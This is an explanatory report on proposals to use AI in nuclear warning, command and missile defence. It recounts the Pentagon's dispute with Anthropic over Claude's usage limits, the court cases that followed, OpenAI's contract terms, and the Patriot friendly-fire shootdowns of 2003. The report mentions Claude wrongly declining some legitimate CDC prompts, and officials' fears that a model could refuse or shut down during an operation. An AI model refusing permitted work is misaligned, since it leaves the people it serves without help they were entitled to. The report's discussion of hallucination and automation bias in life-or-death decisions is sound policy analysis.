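# AI in nuclear command and time-critical military response: the proposals and the reliability case against them

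## How nuclear warning and command work, and where AI could enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that a state uses to detect a nuclear attack and to give and carry out nuclear orders. According to estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the American version has about 250 component systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Planners require the system to ensure that the weapons always fire when the president orders it and never fire otherwise.

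Computers have sorted radar data for this system since the 1950s, but recent proposals go further. Some people want AI to advise the officers and leaders who judge a warning of attack, and others want it to shoot down incoming missiles. Both are official projects. A few have suggested letting AI launch the retaliation, an idea that two scholars put forward in the United States in their own names. The US government says it is not considering giving the launch decision to AI, and its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, as the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) records, promises to keep a human "in the loop".

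### One warning, minute by minute

Much of the procedure is secret, so public accounts come from former insiders and from researchers who interviewed them. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, worked out a timetable for a Russian attack.

A missile fired at the United States from Russian soil burns its engines for four to seven minutes, and infrared satellites detect the heat about a minute after launch. Ground stations relay the data to three headquarters: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces from Nebraska; and the command centre in the Pentagon. By the fourth minute, the warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America.

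That first grade rests largely on one kind of sensor. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes the checks on it. Analysts weigh the data against the international situation. A second source that works on a different physical principle, normally radar, must confirm what the satellites detected. Officers and officials then hold a conference to pool any other information they have, and sometimes conclude at this stage that the warning was false.

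The radar check comes roughly ten minutes after an intercontinental missile is launched, because the five radar stations, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, have a range of about 3,000 miles (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). By then, on Blair's timetable, the head of STRATCOM has already briefed the president on the threat, the possible responses and the likely deaths in Russia. Knight-Boyle points out that a president could order a strike before the radars provide any data.

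Accounts differ on how the president joins the call. General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that the process moves from junior to senior people and reaches the president only if necessary, though officers would probably skip the intermediate steps in an apparent all-out surprise attack. Blair thought the STRATCOM commander might simply ring the president's mobile phone. The defence secretary and other advisers join if they can do so in time, but Blair wrote that they only listen unless the president asks for their views.

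A president who wants to strike can choose from a book of prepared options in the "football", a briefcase carried by a military aide. He proves his identity with a code on a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon centre turns his choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. Blair puts the president's order at minute 17 and its transmission at minutes 18 to 20. Crews then compare the codes in the message with their own, and the land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. Russian warheads begin to explode between minutes 27 and 30. American submarines start firing a little later. Nobody can recall a missile in flight. Mistakes can happen at this end of the chain too. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM sent out a practice launch order as a real one.

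On this timetable the president has about seven minutes to deliberate, from the tenth minute to the seventeenth. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best, and a brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives a maximum of twelve. These estimates depend on how much time each author sets aside for judging the warning and launching the missiles. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, gives 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an intercontinental attack but only minutes for missiles fired from submarines. A missile fired from a submarine close to the coast might land in ten to fifteen minutes, before the president on Blair's timetable had given any order.

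### Launch under attack and the demand for speed

Nothing in the physics obliges a president to answer before the warheads land. The hurry comes mostly from an option that the United States keeps open, launch under attack: firing nuclear missiles after a warning of attack but before the incoming warheads arrive. (Hays reserves the phrase for a launch after the first explosions. Lewis and most other writers use it in the earlier sense.)

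The option exists mainly because of missiles in silos, which cannot move and whose locations an enemy knows. Submarines on patrol can hide and bombers can relocate with enough notice, so neither normally requires a decision within minutes. Chambers and colleagues conclude that the pressure to fire the silo missiles would be high only in a massive attack on American nuclear forces that had a good chance of success. They consider such an attack extremely unlikely. After a small attack, hundreds of the missiles would remain. They also say that a president who expects to die, or to lose contact with the forces, may want to give the order quickly, while it can still get through.

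People inside the US government have argued about firing on warning for half a century. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, published by the National Security Archive (2019), favoured it as the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. A critique from the Carter administration conceded that a president could decide within minutes but objected that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

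Supporters of the option argue that it deters attack, because an attacker who cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos has less reason to try. Chambers and colleagues advise keeping it for this reason, though they note that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on it. Critics reply that hidden submarines already guarantee retaliation, so the option adds little deterrence and exposes the country to a launch on a false alarm. That danger depends largely on how likely a false alarm is to reach the president and be believed. Chambers and colleagues think this is very unlikely, partly because officers identified every past false warning before it reached a presidential decision.

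Launch under attack also determines how much a saved minute matters, and therefore much of AI's value in this field. If software could confirm or dismiss a warning two minutes sooner, the president would have two more minutes to decide. Hays thinks this could allow longer conferences with more people on the line. But quicker assessments could just as easily lead everyone to expect quicker decisions. The speed would be much less useful to a country that planned to absorb an attack before responding.

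### Advice, interception and launch

AI could do three different jobs in this system, and an error costs something different in each.

Decision support is AI that sorts data, assesses warnings or suggests options while a person decides. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the US Space Force. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators have fewer false tracks to investigate. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants language models to help the Pentagon understand how a crisis might escalate, though he thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. A mistake in decision support may mislead people into missing a real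 attack or believing in a false one, and the damage depends on whether an officer or the president notices the mistake in time.

In automated interception, a defensive system can select and fire at incoming missiles or aircraft without an order for each shot. The US Army's Patriot batteries can work this way. The best argument for automation is that operators may have only seconds to act. A missed shot lets the missile through. A shot at the wrong target can kill the crew of a friendly plane or the passengers of an airliner, but it does not launch a nuclear weapon.

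An automatic retaliation system could order or launch a nuclear strike without a new decision by national leaders. The usual example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which The Washington Times (2024) likened to a system that would fire missiles if a first strike had killed a country's leadership. Such a system would start the war it was meant to deter if it fired on a false alarm. It could also fail to retaliate after a real attack, and an enemy who suspected this flaw beforehand would have less to fear.

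Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what the system does. An interceptor that misses one missile in ten may still be well worth having, but a launch system that mistook one false alarm in ten for an attack would be intolerable.

### What reliability means

A warning system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm. The aurora, solar glare, radio interference and satellites can all trigger the sensors by resembling a launch. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 STRATCOM manual on missile warning. (This is Peter Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute, not Peter Hays.) The manual treats the rate of mistaken reports as something operators can adjust but never bring to zero.

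Adjusting the alarm threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose software gives every signal a score, and the alarm sounds when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Harmless signals average 0, real missiles average 3, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the software misses about 7% of missiles and sounds the alarm for about 7% of harmless signals. Raising the threshold to 2.5 cuts false alarms to 0.6% but increases misses to 31%. Lowering it to 1 cuts misses to 2% but increases false alarms to 16%.

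Requiring two sensors to agree also reduces false alarms but increases misses. If a satellite and a radar must both score above 1.5, and their errors are independent, false alarms drop from 7% to under 0.5%, because the two rates multiply. Misses rise to about 13%. These figures depend on that independence, and a fault in a computer that handles both signals could produce two confirmations of the same mistake. To lower both kinds of error, engineers have to reduce the overlap between the scores for missiles and clutter, with better sensors or with software that distinguishes the two more sharply. The serious case for AI in missile warning is that it could provide such software.

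Commanders balance speed against accuracy differently for different threats. Hayes found that for short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, the manual puts speed first and accepts more false reports, which makes sense when the usual response is to take shelter. For an attack on the United States, it requires warning to be "unambiguous", which Hayes considers unrealistic because real information tends to be so degraded. Time pressure also loosens the checks. In peacetime, an operator in the short-range warning system must take two separate actions to release a report, but in a crisis or war the site commander may reduce that to one.

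Reliability also includes repeatability. If a system can assess the same data differently a minute later, last month's successful test gives an officer little evidence of how it will perform tonight. The software also has to stay within its instructions. A program assigned to assess a warning should not start recommending targets, however accurate its assessments. The military establishes these properties through certification, which Hays describes as a formal process to make sure that a system will perform exactly as intended, even in an extreme crisis. He adds that certification developed around closed systems and that newer designs, including those that use AI, strain the process.

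### Older software and language models

Most of the automation in warning and defence has been narrow. Hays traces it from SAGE, a 1950s air-defence network whose computers processed radar data and guided interceptions, to the satellites of the 1970s, whose software picked out missile plumes from the infrared background. Such programs follow written rules or learn from sensor data, and they choose among a few outputs, such as missile or not missile. They make mistakes, but engineers can list most kinds of mistake in advance and test for them.

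A large language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is an AI system trained on text that produces text. It can summarise intelligence reports, answer questions and draft options on almost any subject. This breadth makes it attractive in a crisis, when interpreting the other side's intentions is often harder than detecting a launch. Agahi doubts that AI systems have the political and military context to interpret those intentions. The breadth also makes testing harder, because neither the questions nor the answers come from a fixed list. Testing is harder still because models commonly generate text with an element of chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Models also hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. If a radar program reports a missile that does not exist, a language model can add a persuasive explanation of why it was launched.

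The usual safeguard for either kind of software is a person who checks it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens that safeguard, and the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* lists it among the dangers for leaders under stress. Hays cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the highly automated Aegis combat system, as a warning about machines that leave people too little time to think. Its crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. But the US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while members of the crew, expecting an attack, reported that it was descending towards them.

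## The Pentagon's missile-attack question to Anthropic and the contracts that followed

In the winter of 2025–26, during contract negotiations with Anthropic, a senior Pentagon official asked the company's head whether the military could use its Claude models against missiles flying towards the United States. The question was about interception, where the case for automation is strongest, not about launching a nuclear strike. The two sides still disagree about the answer. When the talks failed, the government tried to cut Anthropic off from military work, and Anthropic sued. Meanwhile, its competitors were signing their own agreements.

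American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which reconstructs the dispute from emails and sworn statements. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" instead. Its negotiator was Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who had taken charge of the military's AI work in August. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated for the company. (The administration now calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, and most documents in the dispute use that name.)

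### Four versions of one conversation

Albergotti (2026) first reported the story on the news site Semafor on 24 February, in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. Within days, the Philadelphia Inquirer ran *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a reprint of a Washington Post article. Michael then gave his own account on a podcast, which The Republic, an Indiana newspaper, covered in early March, and again in a court declaration of 24 March.

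| Account | When | The threat | Anthropic's reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, from people familiar with the administration | Early December 2025 | Hypersonic missiles | Check with Anthropic during the attack |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, from a defence official | January 2026 | An intercontinental ballistic missile | Call us and we'll work it out (the official's paraphrase) |
| Michael's podcast interview, in The Republic | At some point in three months of talks | A Chinese hypersonic missile, with 90 seconds to respond | An exception for that case |
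| Michael's declaration, in the district court's order | 4 December 2025 | None in the passage quoted | Call in real time for an exception to a red line |

An Anthropic spokesman told Albergotti that the officials' version was "patently false" and that every draft the company proposed would have let its models support missile defence.

The Post's reporters treated the meeting they described and the one Albergotti described as the same, so one of the dates is probably wrong, and Michael's declaration supports December. The kind of missile matters more than the date because it determines whether there is time for a phone call. An intercontinental missile from Russia takes close to half an hour to arrive, which is long enough to call a software supplier, though it would be odd to do so during an attack. The version Michael gave on a podcast allows 90 seconds, which rules out a call.

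Michael's account on the podcast also supports part of Anthropic's case. He said that when he raised the hypersonic missile scenario, the company offered an exception, and when he raised a drone swarm, it offered another. He objected to negotiating exceptions one by one because he could not predict twenty years of military uses. In his declaration, he instead describes a rule that the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" before crossing a red line.

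One guess that would reconcile these versions is that somebody at Anthropic said in December that the Pentagon could call about uses the contract had not foreseen, and Michael took that as the answer to his missile question too. Anthropic may instead have offered the exception after the meeting, to repair the damage. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage restrictions. Her finding suggests that Anthropic did not seek a standing right of approval, but a written record cannot settle what Amodei said aloud.

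None of the accounts explains what Claude would have done. Narrow programs that read radar and infrared data already track missiles and guide interceptors, and it isn't obvious what a model built to produce text would add in 90 seconds. Michael came closest when he said a human operator might not be able to spot the target by eye.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

On 26 February, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic would not permit two uses of Claude, one of which was mass surveillance of Americans. He argued that the government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can now assemble those scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life.

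The other was fully autonomous weapons, by which he meant weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He objected that today's most capable models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them, so supplying the models for that use would endanger American troops and civilians. He added that such weapons lack the judgement of trained soldiers and need guardrails that do not yet exist. He still thought they might prove critical to defending democracy, and he called the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital to it. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

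The emails in the court record contain a longer version of the same argument. In January Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations. Lin's order describes the underlying problem, which is that a language model can depart from what its developers intended or carry over mistaken judgements from its training data, and that the risk grows when it acts with little or no supervision.

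The February statement is thin evidence because Amodei cited no test and gave no error rate. Readers cannot tell how far short the models fell or what result would have satisfied him. His claim was also about the models of early 2026 and needs new evidence for each later generation. An objection based on reliability should weaken as models improve, and Amodei's offer of joint research suggests that he expected it to. His objection to surveillance would not weaken in the same way, since a more capable model makes surveillance easier. Anthropic also gave a reason that was not technical, telling the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

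The exception for missile defence appears to conflict with Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon, which covers a system that picks out incoming missiles and fires at them without a human order. Yet Albergotti reports that at a meeting on 24 February Amodei repeated that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence. The two positions are compatible if the acceptable error rate depends on what the weapon might hit by mistake. Michael, whose position on interception was close to Amodei's, made nearly that argument on the podcast. He said an automatic shot at a hypersonic missile was low-risk because it would happen in space and the only target would be a weapon on its way to attack. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

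### The Pentagon's case for "all lawful uses"

Michael's main argument was that a contract that bans a category of use and then lists exceptions works only if the negotiators can think of the exceptions in advance. He argued that a military cannot do that for a technology whose uses keep changing. An unnamed Pentagon official made the same argument about battlefield operations, telling Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

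Congress and the courts set limits on the armed forces, and officials are accountable for staying within them. In the Pentagon's view, a company that adds its own limits is taking power that nobody elected it to hold. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, and wanted only to use AI for all lawful purposes.

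Officials also pointed to the January 2026 American raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to Albergotti, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude, what part the model had played. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed concern, and the district court's order records as undisputed that Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection. The episode shows that an employee's question was enough to alarm the department, but not that Anthropic tried to stop an operation.

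A lawful use of a model can still fail, because the law determines what the military may do but is a much weaker guide to whether a particular model can do it. The Pentagon's best reply is that it does its own testing. Lin found that the department and outside cloud providers evaluate every new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, and that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests. On this view, Anthropic's opinion of its model is useful advice, but the Pentagon decides whether to use it. The quality of that decision depends on how closely the tests resemble the real task, and a missile attack on the United States is hard to reproduce in a test.

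A third position, taken by the legal site Lawfare, is that Congress should write these rules. Albergotti quotes its objection to "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO."

### What the missile question tests

As Albergotti reports it, Michael's hypothetical assumes that Claude could stop the missiles. This sets aside Claude's reliability, so the only question left is whether Anthropic would permit its use. Refusing looks absurd to anyone who accepts the assumption, but Anthropic says it never refused.

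Both men would have found it harder to say how often the model might mistake a satellite or an airliner for a missile, how anyone had measured this, and whether an operator could stop a bad shot in time. Amodei's published argument is about reliability questions like these, which the hypothetical does not address.

Even as a test of authority, the missile-attack question is less useful than it sounds. Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions on military use were only contractual. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. An officer facing a real attack could technically have used Claude without calling Anthropic first, leaving any contract dispute for later.

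The model itself could have caused trouble, though, because developers train models to refuse some requests. A refusal at the wrong moment would matter far more than a contract clause. In 2025 Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version rather than the one built for government. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin saw no sign of malice or negligence. But a commander would consider a system unreliable if it might decline a legitimate order, while Amodei's concern about reliability is that it might fire at the wrong target. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on AI weapons in the Biden administration, said in the Post's article that the Pentagon doubted Anthropic would be a reliable vendor and that Anthropic feared misuse of its technology.

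Saying yes to interception in answer to Michael's question also does not support letting a model judge a warning of nuclear attack, let alone order retaliation. A mistaken shot in space wastes an interceptor and perhaps destroys a satellite, which is far less serious than a mistake in either of those decisions.

### From the ultimatum to the supply-chain label

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting in a declaration that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave it until the evening of 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department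 or its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. Nolan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that, in the company's view, the Pentagon's final draft made "virtually no progress" and its legal wording would have let the military disregard the safeguards at will. The insults in the headline came from Michael.

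President Trump announced on 27 February that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and similar agencies to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

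The designation was narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 5 March that the designation covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department, which left most of Anthropic's business unaffected.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two statutes, so the dispute split into two cases, which Anthropic (2026) distinguishes in its appeal brief. One designation rests on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, a procurement law for sensitive military computer systems, and Anthropic challenged it before Lin in San Francisco. The other rests on section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged it directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

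Anthropic won the San Francisco case on 27 August 2026. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that the company did not fit the definition. The Pentagon's reasoning came from a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government offered no evidence that Anthropic could do this, and by the end of the case it had dropped the point and argued instead that Anthropic might quietly build its own moral views into a future model. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model before using it. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

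Lin traced the remaining issue, a lack of trust, to Anthropic's public criticism. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She struck down the section 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start. In April it declined to suspend the second designation while the case went on. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial harm to one company against judicial management of military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September a panel ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. In the majority opinion, as summarised in Defense News' *US appeals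 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas found the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. He took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in its own systems and in its contractors' work on them.

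The later decision did not overturn the earlier one, because the D.C. Circuit does not hear appeals from San Francisco and the two judgments concern different statutes. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, but Lin's order still protects Anthropic from the wider ban and the boycott. The judges disagree on whether the government was punishing the company for what it said.

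Their treatment of reliability is odder. Amodei had argued that models were too unpredictable for certain weapons, and at a hearing in May two of the appeals judges used the same premise against him. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas's concern "that the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao's description of it as "a fundamental black box". If unpredictability is enough to make a supplier a risk, the label would seem to fit any company selling a language model, including those the Pentagon chose in Anthropic's place. Katsas's stronger point was his worry about a model that stops when its owner's rules require it to. But Lin found that Anthropic could not intervene in a deployed model, so that worry applies only to refusals the company has trained into it, and the Pentagon can look for those in its tests.

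On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, raises a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

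The Pentagon went ahead with replacing Anthropic's models while litigation continued. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the military was speeding up the move and had begun to deploy other companies' models, tuned for its own use. The terms those companies accepted therefore matter more for future military work than the terms Anthropic wanted.

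### OpenAI's contract and nuclear decision support

OpenAI reached its agreement on the day Trump banned Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces what the company considers the relevant clauses and lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no "high-stakes automated decisions". The third looks like the one that would cover nuclear command, but OpenAI's only example of it is a "social credit" system, in which a government scores its citizens.

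The contract language is narrower than the red line. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, but it may not let the system "assume other high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under law, regulation or department policy. The contract therefore forbids the Pentagon to automate decisions that the government's own rules already reserve for people, but it does not itself identify any decision as too important for a machine.

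A senior official told the Post that Pentagon policy requires a human in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons. As long as that policy holds, the clause makes it a breach of contract to let a model take that decision.

On a plain reading, the clause allows a model to support decisions as long as it does not "assume" them. Suppose a model reads the satellite data and intelligence reports during an alarm and tells the officers at NORAD that an attack is probably real. An officer reports high confidence, and the president, with a few minutes left, orders a strike. People formally made every decision in this chain, but a hurried officer who accepts the model's assessment without checking it has handed over much of the judgement. On the same reading, the model could also draft the list of strike options or predict how Russia would respond.

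The confidence grade is a borderline case. If a rule requires an officer to approve the grade, the contract protects that step. If the rules reserve only the final decision to use nuclear weapons for humans, the Pentagon could let a model issue the grade by itself and still comply.

Another problem with tying the limits to policy is that the Pentagon writes its own policies and can change them. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the terms. The published clauses only partly support this. They give the date of one directive on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing, but the wording on human approval has no date. OpenAI's assurance also doesn't mention high-stakes decisions, the category that would include nuclear advice. Unpublished parts of the contract may address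 this. Under the published text, if the Pentagon stopped requiring human approval for a step in nuclear command, the contractual limit on that step would probably lapse too.

Besides the wording, OpenAI relies on supplying its models only through the cloud, running its own safety software around them, and keeping staff with security clearances involved. It argues that cloud-only access rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model running on the weapon itself (an "edge device"). That is plausible for a drone that may lose its radio link. But cloud-only access does not restrict nuclear decision support, because a headquarters in Nebraska or Colorado can consult a model in a data centre as easily as any office can.

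OpenAI's safety software lets it verify for itself whether the Pentagon is respecting the red lines, because the company can run and update classifiers, programs that check how people are using the model. Anthropic could not do this with Claude. The monitoring on its government version could not intervene, and the company could not read the results. Anyone who feared that a supplier might interfere during an operation should therefore have worried more about OpenAI's arrangement, yet the Pentagon signed it. This suggests that the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic's claim to set limits, and to the public argument about them, than to any practical ability to enforce them.

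Amodei criticized the deal in an internal memo, which the press obtained and Lin's order describes, calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". OpenAI says its safeguards are stronger than those in Anthropic's original contract. It also told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the supply-chain label. If the Pentagon breaks the terms, OpenAI's stated remedy is to end the contract, which would come too late to affect a decision in a nuclear crisis.

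### Google and xAI

Michael said on the podcast that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had all accepted "all lawful use", although some of them still had to prepare their systems for classified work. At the end of February, officials told the Post that the leading companies had agreed to this for unclassified work and that xAI had also signed for classified systems. Nolan's account matches this for xAI and OpenAI. None of these reports mentions a separate restriction on autonomous weapons or high-stakes decisions in the Google or xAI terms, but short press summaries could easily have left one out.

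More than 100 Google employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for limits like Anthropic's on military use of the Gemini models. Over 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed an open letter backing Anthropic.

For nuclear advice, the difference between these agreements may be smaller than the publicity around OpenAI's red lines suggests. Under a bare "all lawful purposes" clause, the Pentagon must still follow the law and, until it changes them, its own policies. OpenAI's clause on high-stakes decisions refers to the same rules. It makes a breach of policy a breach of contract too, which gives the company grounds to end the agreement, but it adds no limit on what a model may tell an officer who is assessing a warning.

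## Automated missile defence: Patriot in 2003 and the plans for Golden Dome

The US Army's Patriot, a truck-mounted system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, entered service in 1984 and could fire at incoming missiles without a human order. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged every Iraqi ballistic missile that threatened the areas they defended. They also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Golden Dome, the planned missile defence of the whole United States, would use more automation against much faster targets.

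### How a Patriot battery classifies a track

A Patriot radar follows each object in the sky as a "track", and the software classifies the track mainly by how it moves. The battery also sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The software shows the operators its conclusion as an icon for a missile or an aircraft, as MIT Technology Review describes, and they have to call up the data behind it separately.

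*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army took the logic of automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard fired at would have been hostile, and a wasted shot would have mattered little in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, calls its software "brittle" in these conditions because it handles ambiguous cases badly. He also says that automatic mode gives operators few chances to intervene.

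At first the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for people to work through each step of an engagement. Hawley thinks the Army came home overconfident, and it then cut its crews' training and experience. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

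### The Tornado

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it flying straight at the battery. The aircraft did not answer the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen instantly.

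The RAF's board of inquiry blamed eight factors, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). One was the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which was so broad that a descending Tornado fit it. The definition covered models from all over the world, but the board thought it should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

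The Tornado's IFF unit also had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not set off a warning in the cockpit. The battery was sending the encrypted IFF query correctly but had never loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. If the power failure disabled the whole unit, those codes would not have saved the plane, though the board still counted their absence as a factor. Because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from America, its crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and so knew little about what else was flying.

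The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board concluded that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile. Still, the case suggests that human approval is not a safeguard in itself. The crew decided to fire, within their rules, but added almost nothing to the software's judgement because they had almost no other information.

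### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley writes that they left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April a missile track appeared that was later traced to electromagnetic interference with the radar. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, his order was enough to fire them. On Hawley's account, the interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker and detected a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

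The military's own summary differs. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command concluded that two batteries and the command post all mistook the jet itself for a missile, with each report making the others more confident, and that the command post ordered the launch.

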